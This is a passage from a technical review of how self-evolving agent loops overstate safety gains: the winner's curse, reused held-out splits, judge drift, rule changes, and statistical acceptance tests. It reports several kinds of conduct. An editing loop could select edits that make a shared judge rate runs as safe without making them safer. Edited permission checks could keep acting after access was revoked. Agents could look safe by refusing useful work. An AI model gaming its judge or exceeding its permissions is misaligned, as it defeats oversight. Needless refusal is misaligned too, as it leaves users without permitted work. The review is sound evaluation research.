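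If good candidates are rare, a larger share of the apparent improvements will be candidates that don't help but scored well by chance. In the pre-registered runs with 16 items, the loops accepted 69 changes, 13 of which lowered true accuracy by at least 1.8 points. With 256 items, they accepted 150 changes, 17 of which lowered it by at least that much. *PACE* (2026) points out that such a loop keeps accepting worthless changes even when no real improvement is available.

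### A lucky incumbent can block improvements

An accepted version keeps its lucky score in the next round, and every new candidate has to beat that score. Suppose an incumbent with a true unsafe rate of 8.6% measured 4.3% when the loop accepted it. The table gives the chance that a new candidate will measure a lower unsafe rate than the incumbent in 150 independent rollouts, depending on whether the loop uses the incumbent's stored score or runs the incumbent another 150 times.

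| Candidate's true unsafe rate | Beats the stored score of 4.3% | Beats a fresh measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (safer) | 28% | 83% |
| 8.6% (equally safe) | 2% | 46% |
| 11.7% (less safe) | under 1% | 16% |

Comparing against the stored score rejects most real improvements of this size, but also nearly all harmful changes. When most proposals are harmful, this may be worth the missed improvements. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for simple search algorithms. Measuring the incumbent again can make it look worse than it is, and the algorithm then easily accepts a worse candidate.

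Hu and Tang call the blocking effect lock-in and offer it as a possible mechanism, because their evidence is mixed. In separate exploratory runs, the share of candidates that looked better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that were better on held-out items fell only to 16%, which suggests that the loop was missing improvements. But most of those improvements were too small to distinguish from zero. The share with gains above 1.8 points fell to 2.3%, close to the 1.7% that looked better.

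They also tried drawing new selection items every round, which removes the incumbent's old advantage. The loop then accepted twice as many changes, and 39% of them were harmful instead of 25%. Its final true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This comparison covers one task with three runs of each method, and the difference in harmful changes could be due to chance.

The strength of lock-in depends on whether the candidate's score is inflated for the same reason as the incumbent's. A small edit may keep an instruction that happens to suit the selection tasks, and then the candidate's score will also be too high. But lucky rollouts don't carry over to the candidate, so lock-in could be stronger for agents whose behavior varies between runs.

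### Lower test scores in HarnessOpt-Bench

Agent harnesses show a similar pattern. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve the harnesses of other agents on four benchmarks. The models could study individual attempts at development tasks but saw only overall scores on separate validation tasks. The researchers then scored each final harness on hidden test tasks. The final test score was below the best validation score in 115 (71%) of the 162 runs with a validation score.

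If the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, about half the runs should score lower on the test. But the test tasks may simply be harder, so Ursekar and colleagues say only that the best validation score is optimistic. Each benchmark has one fixed split, with 36 to 98 validation tasks, so an unusually hard test set would lower the scores of all runs on that benchmark together. The 162 runs are therefore not independent comparisons and can't settle whether selection caused the lower test scores.

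An evaluator could estimate the difference in difficulty between the two sets by scoring the starting harness on both. That harness wasn't selected for its scores, so a gap between them would reflect the tasks and ordinary noise. Hu and Tang make the same correction by subtracting the starting instruction's inflation from the final instruction's.

### From accuracy to safety

Hu and Tang measured accuracy on questions with a single answer and did not test agents. The winner's curse will affect any safety score that contains chance errors and that the loop uses to choose a version. The size of the effect depends on several things that may differ between accuracy and safety.

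One limit on the inflation is the unsafe rate itself. A version that is unsafe in 8.6% of rollouts can't look more than 8.6 points safer than it is, so an inflation of 13 to 20 points is impossible. The error can still be large relative to the rate. Among 20 versions with a true unsafe rate of 2%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no unsafe outcomes in 150 independent rollouts. A loop that keeps the best-scoring version would select that one, with a measured unsafe rate of zero.

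The amount of noise also differs. Hu and Tang scored each instruction once per item at temperature 0. They expect random rollouts to increase the winner's curse if the true differences between candidates stay the same.

Safety edits may also succeed more often than instruction rewrites. A new rule that forbids a dangerous action can easily make an agent safer, though it may also make the agent less useful. If most edits help, fewer of the accepted ones will have scored well only by luck. An evaluator can check this by scoring a sample of accepted and rejected candidates on fresh tasks.

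### Accepting any rise in safety

Safety Harness Evolution accepts any version that raises measured safety without lowering measured usefulness. *SAGE* (2026) criticizes a similar rule in SkillOpt, which keeps any edit that raises its score, for ignoring noise.

The winner's curse still applies when a loop tests only one candidate per round. If the loop stores the best score so far and replaces the incumbent only when a candidate beats it, the final version is the best-scoring version tested. Twenty rounds therefore produce about the same inflation as choosing among 20 versions at once. The history published by Qu and colleagues suggests that their loop works this way, because the incumbent's score stayed flat from round 5 to round 16 although the loop ran that harness again in every round.

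Suppose the study's safety score were the attack success rate over 150 rollouts, the true rate were 8.6% for every version, and the same tasks were risky for all of them. Differences between versions would then come from run-to-run noise, not the choice of tasks. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3 within tasks, that noise would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. Keeping the best-scoring version would make the final harness look about 3.6 points safer than it was, which is more than the study's reported improvement of 3.1 points.

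Such a loop would also appear to make progress. If the starting harness and 20 candidates were equally safe, the kth version tested would have a 1/k chance of setting a new record. The loop would accept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/21, or about 2.6 candidates on average, most of them early. It would accept five or more, as Safety Harness Evolution did, about 10% of the time.

The usefulness condition makes such lucky acceptances rarer. If a candidate is exactly as safe and useful as the incumbent and the loop measures both afresh, the candidate will pass the safety comparison about half the time and, if the errors are independent, both comparisons about a quarter of the time. But among candidates that pass, safety is overstated by as much as before, and usefulness is now overstated too. An agent could lose a little usefulness with each accepted edit while its measured usefulness never fell. With stored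 scores, later candidates have to match a lucky usefulness score as well as beat a lucky safety score.

The errors may not be independent. When an agent refuses a task, the rollout is safe but useless, so a run of chance refusals raises measured safety and lowers measured usefulness. The condition would then block more of the candidates that scored as safe by chance.

The 3.1-point improvement that Qu and colleagues report does not include this inflation, because they measured it on 185 tasks that were not used to choose the harness.

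## What a held-out split protects against, and what it does not

A loop that evolves an agent can use tasks for three purposes: proposing changes, selecting which changes to keep, and measuring how safe the result is. The editing model proposes changes after reading the records of runs, including the failures. The loop then uses task scores to select changes. Safety Harness Evolution uses the same 15 tasks for proposing and selecting changes, and uses the 185 held-out tasks only to measure safety.

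Overfitting biases a task's score when the editing model is shown the task, and the winner's curse biases it when the loop uses the score to decide what to keep. Some researchers still call a split "held-out" when its scores decide what the loop keeps, because the editing model is never shown it.

### "Held-out" tasks that select changes

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve their own harnesses on 64 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The editing model received failures only from the held-in tasks. The loop ran each candidate harness on both the held-in and held-out tasks, and accepted it if neither score fell and at least one rose. The loop therefore used the held-out tasks for selection, and the study's main results come from those same tasks.

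The published percentages fit 43 held-in and 21 held-out tasks with two attempts at each. With the model MiniMax M2.5, successful attempts on the held-out tasks rose from 17 to 26 out of 42. Luck probably explains only part of such a large rise, but measuring how much would require tasks that the acceptance rule does not use. If all attempts were independent, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass the rule about 28% of the time, and each such pass would raise at least one of the scores. The paper also points out that no accepted harness lowered either score, which follows from the rule itself.

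Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, also call the tasks they use for selection "held-out". Their method, RSEA, rewrites an agent's strategy, skills and procedures after runs on one set of tasks and scores each rewrite on a second set. It keeps the best-scoring version only if that version beats the original agent. Unlike *Self-Harness*, the study reports results on a third set. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, each run five times, the evolved agent succeeded 69.3% of the time and the original 64.6%.

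The held-out split protects against edits that fit only the tasks that inspired them. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this check, the agent scored 100% on the tasks it had learned from and 33 points lower, about 67%, on the test. If the test tasks were the same with and without the check, then the check mostly prevented a misleading score and made little difference to the agent.

Nguyen and colleagues call their procedure "monotone-safe", meaning that evolution never makes the agent perform worse; the term has nothing to do with harm. The guarantee covers only the measured score on the second set. The first and second sets together had 30 household tasks, so at a 65% success rate the score on the second set has a standard error of more than 8.7 points. With that much noise, a worse version can easily score higher. On one type of household task, the evolved agent's test score was 6.5 points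 lower.

Qu and colleagues use the labels the other way round. They call their results on the 185 untouched tasks "held-in", apparently because those tasks come from the same benchmark as the 15 evolution tasks. Readers therefore have to check the acceptance rule rather than the label to find out what a split can show.

Some overfitting is visible in the edits to an agent. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to improve a command-line agent's prompt, then tested the agent on a larger set that included new tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and most of the new text consisted of lessons named after individual tasks. The edited agent passed 54.5% of attempts on the larger set, and the original passed 56.8%. These percentages are consistent with 22 tasks attempted twice each, so the difference would be a single attempt. The prompt's text is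 therefore better evidence of overfitting than the scores. Wang and colleagues work for the company whose method did best in their comparison.

### Five premises

People who use a held-out split usually want to argue that safety improved on the held-out tasks, so the loop made the agent safer. The argument needs five premises:

1. The loop did not use the held-out tasks to propose or select changes.
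2. The held-out tasks are not near-copies of the evolution tasks, such as variants written from the same template.
3. They are the same kind of tasks that the agent will meet in deployment.
4. The judge is equally accurate before and after evolution.
5. The rules about what the agent may do stay the same after the test.

*Self-Harness* does not satisfy the first premise, but Safety Harness Evolution does. The other four premises can fail even when the loop never uses the held-out tasks, and more rollouts on the same split can't fix any of them.

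### Splitting by task, by scenario or by benchmark

The simplest way to make a split is to divide the tasks at random. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for HARD, a method that evolves an agent's security policy and its rules for blocking dangerous tool calls. They sort the tasks by a hash of each task's identifier and cut the list in half. Across four types of attack, this gives 290 tasks for evolution and 294 for testing. HARD adopts every update, so it needs no selection set.

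This method prevents researchers from choosing easy test tasks, and anyone can reproduce the split. But it ignores what the tasks contain. AgentHarm, for example, has four variants of each of its 110 base tasks. If an evaluator randomly split the 440 requests in half, about 88% of the test requests would have at least one variant in the evolution half. An edit that fits one variant could then pass the test on another. Keeping all variants of a base task in the same half avoids this.

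A stricter method is to reserve whole scenarios. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evolves a safety harness together with a guard, a model that judges whether an agent's next step is risky. It uses 1,024 tasks for evolution, 200 to choose between versions of the guard, and 300 for the final test. In the final test, 200 tasks come from four Agent Security Bench scenarios that appear in neither of the other sets. The other 100 are a random share of Agent-SafetyBench, so the two parts of the test support different claims.

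New scenarios are a harder test than new tasks, but four scenarios is a small sample. If some scenarios are much more dangerous than others, the 200 tasks behave like four clusters. An evaluator who wants a 95% interval for new scenarios in general would calculate it from the four scenario averages, with a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96.

Cheng and colleagues also score each of the 1,024 evolution tasks before the harness learns from it. The unsafe rate over the whole sequence was 14.0%, compared with 24.1% for a version of Safety Harness Evolution adapted to the same sequence. An evaluator can use this method to test an agent on fresh tasks without reserving any. However, the resulting rate is an average over all versions of the agent, not the rate of the last one.

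The strictest of these methods is to test on a different benchmark. Qu and colleagues evolved their harness on Agent-SafetyBench, then tested it on AgentHarm, where users ask for harmful things directly. The harm score, which measures how far the agent goes in carrying out a harmful request, fell from 19.8% with the starting harness to 9.8% with the evolved one. The agent refused 86.4% of harmful requests, up from 78.4%.

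This is good evidence that the evolved rules are not just patches for 15 tasks. But most of the protection came from the starting harness. The harm score was 51.9% without any harness; the starting harness lowered it by 32 points, and evolution lowered it by another 10.

The rise in refusals is also less certain than it looks. Qu and colleagues write that they used the full AgentHarm dataset of 440 requests, but their published refusal rates fit 176. If they used 176, refusals rose from 138 to 152. That rise is 2.0 standard errors if the requests are independent, but 1.4 if the four variants of each base task have a correlation of 0.3. Comparing the two harnesses request by request might strengthen the evidence, as it can on the other benchmark.

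Results on a different benchmark can also be harder to interpret. If the harm score had not improved, it would have been unclear whether the evolved rules were too narrow or worked well against tampering but did not apply to malicious users.

### Tasks unlike those in deployment

An agent can pass a fair test on one kind of task and meet another kind in use. If a share d of its deployed tasks resembles the held-out ones, the overall change in its unsafe rate is

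dΔ₁ + (1 − d)Δ₂,

where Δ₁ is the change on tasks like those in the test and Δ₂ is the change on all others. Suppose evolution lowers the unsafe rate by 3 points on familiar tasks but raises it by 3 points elsewhere. If half of the deployed tasks are familiar, the agent is no safer overall, and the held-out split still shows an improvement of 3 points.

A held-out split may not predict how well an agent resists attackers, because they can change their methods after they see a defense. Ruan and colleagues tested HARD against fixed malicious requests and against an attacking model that rewrites its request after each failure. Evolution reduced successful fixed attacks from 55 to 10 of 83 tasks, but reduced the adapting attacker's successes only from 30 to 22. The second drop is 1.3 standard errors, ignoring pairing, so it could be due to chance. A held-out split of fixed attacks would have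 made the agent look far better protected against an adapting attacker than it was.

### A judge that both splits share

In Safety Harness Evolution, GPT-5.5 edits the harness and judges both the runs that guide selection and the final runs on the 185 held-out tasks. The loop may therefore select changes that affect GPT-5.5's verdicts more than the agent's safety. For example, a new rule about final messages could make the agent describe its actions in a way that makes GPT-5.5 more likely to judge them safe.

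A held-out split does not protect against a judge that misses more unsafe runs after the agent evolves, because the same judge scores both the selection set and the held-out split. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 10% before and after evolution. The judge flags 90% of unsafe runs by the original agent but only 60% of those by the evolved agent, and it never flags safe runs. The measured rate then falls from 9% to 6% on both sets.

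Two results from Qu and colleagues count against this explanation for their improvement. First, the evolved harness also did better on AgentHarm, where GPT-4o was the judge. Second, when DeepSeek-V3.2 or GLM-5.2 edited the harness instead of GPT-5.5, the attack success rate on the 185 tasks still fell, to 4.3% and 5.9% respectively, so the improvement doesn't depend on having the same model as editor and judge. The second result is weaker evidence because GPT-5.5 still supplied the verdicts that guided those loops.

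An evaluator can reduce the problem by reserving a second judge for the final test, along with the held-out tasks. If both judges miss the same kinds of harm, the second won't help, and the evaluator will still need human labels or direct checks.

### When the rules change after the test

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studied agents that become unsafe because the rules change. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that check permissions before an agent acts, usually to make the checks more efficient while still obeying every rule. Each test was a sequence of events, such as requests, new permissions and revocations. The environment recorded every action itself, so a program couldn't hide an unauthorized action by leaving it out of its report.

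The study used four sets of tests:

- Public tests gave the editor feedback and decided which programs could run.
- Audit tests helped to choose an older program when the loop went back to one.
- Hidden tests only reported results.
- Independently composed tests also only reported, and combined events in ways that the other sets did not, such as longer chains of permissions.

In the main experiments, the public, audit and hidden sets each had 24 sequences, all made from the same templates. Success on the hidden tests therefore shows that a program can handle new examples of familiar situations. The 128 independently composed sequences came from a separate generator, which Zhang and colleagues finished before the experiments that compared old and updated scores.

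The failures came from shortcuts that were once correct. One program stored the agent's permission and checked it again only when the version number of the agent's access token changed. This required fewer checks and passed every test. Then the service introduced delegated permissions, where one person's access depends on a grant to someone else. Revoking that grant removed the agent's permission without changing the token's version number, so the program kept acting. The original program, which checked permission every time, was still correct.

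In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 48 histories of edits, using parts of two published systems for evolving programs. A new rule and tests for it were added after the eighth edit. Every program selected before then had passed the tests that existed at the time. Nobody rescored the old programs under the new rule, so unsafe ones could still rank highest. In 22 of the 48 histories, the system kept selecting the same unsafe program up to the hundredth edit, even though the archive contained a correct one.

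Zhang and colleagues then took the same histories at edit 20, updated all the stored scores, and continued to edit 60. The table compares them with histories that continued for as long with the old scores. "Fully correct" means that a program took no unauthorized action and completed all permitted work.

| Scores used for selection | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
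|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Updated | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

Updating the scores clearly helped. On the independent tests, 23 histories went from unsafe to safe and one went from safe to unsafe. But three of the 48 programs that were perfect on the original tests took unauthorized actions when familiar events occurred in new combinations. More sequences from the same templates would probably not have revealed this, because those templates don't produce such combinations. With current scores and 100 edits, again no programs were unsafe on the original tests, but six were on the independent tests.

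The figure of 22 in 48 is specific to these models and rules. All 22 failures occurred in the 24 histories edited by GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate experiment with Casbin, a real permission system, old scores left 12 of 24 histories unsafe, and the programs that failed were Sonnet's.

A further experiment with 72 histories showed that the programs chosen to run need retesting, not only those the editor used as starting points. Retesting only the starting points left 22 unsafe programs running. Retesting the programs chosen to run left no unsafe programs according to the original tests and two according to the independent tests, and it required 23% more test runs per history. Going back to the last approved version does not replace retesting, because 20 of the 72 programs that had most recently passed all the old tests were unsafe under the new rules.

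Detecting a failure may not stop it, because many loops keep running the current version when they reject all the candidates, even if that version has itself failed. In a study of 198 histories without any change of rules, the loop kept running the program it had just found to be unsafe in all 346 cases where a program was still unsafe after full testing had begun. These cases came from only nine starting programs, and nearly all involved one model, Qwen3 Coder. Safety Harness Evolution also keeps its current version by default. It is safer to go back to an older version that passes the current tests, or to pause the agent if none does.

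A held-out test of the final version also does not measure what happened in earlier rounds. Of 66 histories that Sonnet edited in that study, 39 were unsafe at some point, though all 66 ended with a correct program.

### Agents that are safe because they do little

An agent that refuses every request will pass any test that counts only unsafe outcomes, however carefully the evaluator chose the tasks. Evaluators therefore need to measure usefulness on the held-out tasks as well.

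It also matters whether usefulness is measured with or without attacks. Ruan and colleagues ran HARD with several editing models against attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. When GPT-5.5 wrote the edits, the attack success rate fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, and the agent's success rate on 25 ordinary tasks without attacks was 94.9%. Under attack, however, it completed only 7.2% of its users' tasks, down from 57.8% before evolution. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the editor, the attack success rate was 7.7% and the agent completed 85.3% of tasks under attack, so the loss of usefulness was avoidable.

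Separate averages for safety and task success can hide whether an agent achieves both on the same task, so Cheng and colleagues also report the share of tasks completed both safely and successfully. Adding a fixed guard to an unprotected agent reduced its unsafe rate from 74.7% to 28.1%, but that share rose only from 19.2% to 24.6%. The agent now failed to complete most of the tasks that became safe. The full SafeCoEvo system completed 70.0% of tasks both safely and successfully.

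*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* found a smaller effect of the same kind. With a guard that blocked unauthorized actions, none of the 288 programs was unsafe, but 35 failed to do some of the work they were allowed to do. Full testing from the start produced 288 safe and complete programs that still cost 43% less to run on average than the originals.

In Safety Harness Evolution, the share of held-out tasks that the agent completed under attack rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. The percentages suggest that Qu and colleagues measured this on about 71 of the 185 tasks for each attack. The rise would then be 3.9 standard errors if the rollouts are independent, or 2.6 if rollouts of the same task have a correlation of 0.3. The evidence that evolution made the agent more useful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the agent safer.

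### The cost of leaving tasks untouched

Hu and Tang measured how well a small held-out set can correct the gain a loop reports. They took loops with 16 selection items and scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used to evaluate candidates. The correction removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

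An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as a typical gain. Estimates from the 64 items are right on average over many loops, but a developer usually has only one loop. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

They also tried to correct the gain without untouched items, using the loop's own records to estimate how much of each apparent improvement was luck. Over 151 runs, this removed most of the average overstatement. But for particular combinations of model and task, the corrected gains were still wrong by −8.5 to +5.8 points on average, because the correction can't detect errors that all the candidates share.

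Unsafe rates are usually less noisy than accuracy, but they also change less. If an evaluator ran two harnesses once on each of 64 tasks, and their true unsafe rates were 8.6% and 5.5%, the measured difference would have a standard error of 4.5 points. Pairing the results by task would reduce this to about 3.0 points if the harnesses' outcomes differed on 6% of tasks. The true improvement is 3.1 points, so the standard error would be about as large even with pairing.

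Each held-out task is one that the loop can't use to choose between candidates. If Qu and colleagues had put 100 tasks in each set, instead of 15 in the selection set and 185 in the held-out set, the error from having a limited number of tasks would have been 36% larger in the final result and 61% smaller in the loop's own scores. A larger selection set needn't require more runs per round, since the loop could run each task fewer times. A 100–100 split might therefore produce a safer agent and a slightly less precise report of how safe it is. The held-out results remain unbiased only while no one uses them to make decisions, which is harder to ensure if the evaluator checks them in every round.

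## Reusing one split in every round, and tests that allow for it

A split is no longer independent of the agent once its results influence later versions, even if no person or editing model reads the tasks. The loop keeps some edits partly because they happen to suit the tasks in the split, and every later version contains those edits.

Suppose a loop tries 20 edits one after another on the same 200 tasks and keeps each edit that reduces the number of unsafe outcomes. Each edit changes the outcome of four tasks, and each change is as likely to make the task unsafe as safe, so none of the edits makes the agent safer in general. The loop will still keep about six of them, and the measured unsafe rate will fall by 7.5 percentage points on average, for example from 20% to 12.5%. If the loop had instead tested each edit separately on the original agent and kept only the best one, the false improvement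 would have averaged 1.7 points. The false improvement is larger when edits build on each other because the final version accumulates the chance gains from every edit the loop kept. This happens even though the editing model received only 20 yes-or-no answers about the split.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that analysts also reuse a split when they use its results to adjust settings or decide when to stop. The 185 held-out tasks in Safety Harness Evolution would have become a second selection set if the developers had checked them after every round and stopped at the best score.

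### Limiting what each answer reveals

Dwork and colleagues bound the risk of reusing a split by counting the histories a loop can have. A loop that has learned only k yes-or-no answers from the split can have at most 2^k histories. If the editing model's random choices are held fixed, each history leads to one final version. If the split's estimate for each of these versions has a probability of at most β of being off by more than ε, the probability that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most 2^k × β.

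For n independent tasks with one rollout each, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives β = 2 exp(−2ε²n). Setting the total to 5% gives

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln 40)/(2n)).

With 300 tasks, this guarantees an error of at most 7.8 percentage points if the split is untouched and 17.1 points after 20 answers. To guarantee an error of at most 3 points, an evaluator needs about 2,050 untouched tasks, or 9,750 if the loop has received 20 answers. Twenty rounds of reuse multiply the requirement by almost five, although the answers can form about a million different histories. If the editing model receives scores or records of failed runs, it gets far more information than one yes-or-no answer per round.

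The reusable holdout limits the answers further. The analyst can study one set of data freely but can use the holdout only through a program, which compares the score on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program only confirms this. If they differ too much, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The number of questions the program can answer then grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

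Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply a similar idea to the leaderboards of machine learning competitions, where participants submit new entries after seeing their scores. The leaderboard changes a participant's published score only when a new entry beats the previous best by more than a margin η. It then rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so small lucky gains give the participant nothing to build on. After t entries, the probability that the published score differs from the true score of the best entry by more than ε + η is at most

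exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4t/η) + 1).

With 300 tasks and 20 entries, the best margin is about 0.15, and the formula guarantees only that the published score is within 46 points of the truth. Guaranteeing a score within 10 points requires about 28,500 tasks, and within 3 points, more than a million. For 20 rounds, the simple count of yes-or-no answers gives a better guarantee. The Ladder is designed for much longer series, because its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries.

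These guarantees hold in the worst case, even against a participant who deliberately exploits every published score. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the real competition they examined, and the ordinary leaderboard's errors were mostly within normal chance variation. With a few hundred tasks, the bounds are too loose to certify a safety rate, but they show why a loop should reveal as little as possible about its test results.

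### How PACE decides

*PACE*, published in June 2026, changes the acceptance decision itself. It treats each decision as a series of bets that the candidate is better than the incumbent. For a safety evaluation, the steps would be:

1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task. Skip the task if both are safe or both are unsafe.
2. Start with a wealth of 1. On each discordant pair, bet a fixed fraction λ of the current wealth that the candidate is the safe one.
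3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ if the candidate wins and by 1 − λ if it loses.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.5, the wealth must reach 20. Eight straight wins are enough, because they bring it to 1.5⁸ = 25.6, while seven bring it only to 17.1. Each loss halves the wealth, so the candidate then needs more wins to reach 20.

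| Losses | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |
| 5 | 16 |

If the two versions are equally safe, each bet is fair and the average wealth stays at 1. At most one such candidate in 20 can ever reach a wealth of 20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. The probability of accepting a candidate that is no better is therefore at most 5%, even though the test may stop after any pair. A one-sided McNemar test with a fixed number of tasks can reach the 5% level with five straight wins, so being able to stop early requires three more.

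With a fixed bet of one half, one loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the discordant pairs. A candidate that wins 60% of them is safer, but it has less than an even chance of being accepted, however many tasks the evaluator runs. A smaller bet would let the test detect that candidate, but clear improvements would take longer to pass.

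The next table compares PACE with greedy acceptance, which keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. It assumes 150 independent pairs, of which 6% are discordant on average, and an incumbent with an unsafe rate of 8.6%.

| Candidate's true unsafe rate | Greedy accepts | PACE accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (safer) | 92% | 13% |
| 8.6% (equally safe) | 43% | 0.5% |
| 11.7% (less safe) | 4% | under 0.01% |

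PACE almost never accepts a worthless candidate here, but it also rejects most real improvements. With 500 pairs, it would accept the safer candidate roughly three-quarters of the time.

### PACE against greedy acceptance

In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters evolved their prompts for school mathematics. The loop reused 40 problems to make its decisions, and the study checked each accepted change on 120 others. A change counted as false if accuracy on those 120 problems did not rise.

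When no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false, depending on the model. Over all nine runs, three per model, greedy acceptance kept about 150 changes and PACE kept two, both apparently false.

A false change isn't necessarily harmful. All the changes that greedy acceptance kept for the largest model were false, yet its accuracy ended where it began. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. The check is also noisy, since 120 problems are too few to reliably distinguish a small improvement from none.

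In another experiment, with five runs per model, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the loop could remove for a large gain. PACE made this change and no other. Greedy acceptance kept 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules reached the same accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points with a standard deviation of 4, and greedy acceptance gained 54 with a standard deviation of 30. Stricter acceptance therefore made the lineages more alike, but the difference in gains could be due to chance because greedy acceptance varied so much between runs.

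A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE in this experiment. PACE's betting saved evaluations by stopping early, but requiring stronger paired evidence was enough to prevent the false acceptances. When the harmful instruction was milder, PACE missed part of the improvement, gaining 14 points compared with 18 for greedy acceptance.

### Limits on breaking what already works

An average can improve while the agent starts to fail on tasks it used to handle, so *SAGE* gives a loss more weight than a win. If a loss counts λ times as much, the test must show that the candidate's true share of wins among discordant pairs is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is the ordinary one-sided McNemar test. With λ = 2, the share must be above two-thirds, so the candidate needs eight straight wins at the 5% level instead of five. SAGE also caps the share of previously solved tasks that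 an edit may break.

The study tested SAGE on edits to documents that describe an agent's skills, using five benchmarks and four models. Compared with the same loop under greedy acceptance, SAGE caused fewer solved tasks to fail in 19 of the 20 benchmark-model combinations and had a higher final score in all 20, by an average of 8.7 points. The paper reports no measure of variation between runs, so it is unclear how many of the individual differences are reliable. By the paper's own account, its test covers one fixed comparison and doesn't control errors over a run that reuses the same tasks.

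Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a related rule with two gates. One gate requires the candidate to gain enough on tasks where the current agent fails. The other limits how much its results change on tasks that the agent already handles well. Let L̂ be the measured gain from failed tasks, as a contribution to the overall score, and D̂ the average absolute change on the tasks handled well. The rule requires

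L̂ ≥ τ, D̂ ≤ δ, and τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0,

where τ and δ are thresholds chosen by the evaluator, Ẑ is the current agent's measured failure rate, and the ε terms are bounds on the measurement errors. The last condition ensures that the gain outweighs the largest loss that the measurements allow.

For example, take a failure rate of 8.6%, τ = 4.5 points and δ = 1.6 points. If every error bound is 1 point, the last expression is 1.1 points and the candidate can pass. If every bound is 2 points, it is −0.9 points and no candidate can pass. The theory also requires fresh reference data after each adoption, since the old runs come from an agent no longer in use.

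This rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent gets safer. With δ = 1 point and measurement errors that add up to half a point, it can't approve any further improvement once the agent is safe on about 98.5% of tasks. Cai and colleagues show that a rule that uses evidence of the candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest allowed loss, can approve improvements above that level.

### Controlling errors over a whole run

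PACE limits the probability of a false acceptance for each candidate separately, so errors can still add up over the rounds. Other methods set a limit for the whole run.

The Statistical Gödel Machine, proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2025, limits the probability of even one false acceptance in a run by dividing the permitted error among all the comparisons. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested two variants of it in 30 runs of 30 rounds each. One variant accepted no updates, and the other accepted three in total.

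The paper's own method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are false. A loop that has already accepted several good updates can use a less strict test, because one mistake would be a smaller share of the total. A language model also reviews each proposal and gives promising ones more of the error budget, but the guarantee holds even if those reviews are wrong.

TRUST allows for reused tasks by requiring more evidence from tasks that earlier rounds may have used. The evaluator must choose the size of this allowance, and the guarantee holds only if reuse inflates the scores by no more than that amount. The experiments used an allowance of about 2 points and a tolerance of 10 points, which meant the guarantee covered only updates that made the agent at least 10 points worse. For an agent with an unsafe rate of 8.6%, this tolerance would allow the rate to more than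 double in a single update.

REUSE, from Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, makes no assumption about how much reuse inflates the scores. It returns only the decision to the editing model and divides the error budget among all the histories that such decisions could produce, as in the argument by Dwork and colleagues. With probability at least 95%, every accepted change is then a real improvement. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, the error allowed for each comparison is

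δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could be distributed over the earlier rounds.

The next table applies a total limit of 5% to a run of 20 rounds with one candidate each. It assumes that TRUST divides its budget equally among the rounds.

| Method | What the 5% limits | Error allowed in round 1 | Error allowed in round 20, after five acceptances |
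|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | False acceptance of one candidate | 5% | 5% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Any false acceptance in the run | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| TRUST | Expected share of acceptances that are false | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| REUSE | Any false acceptance, with reused tasks | 1.25% | 1 in 4 billion |

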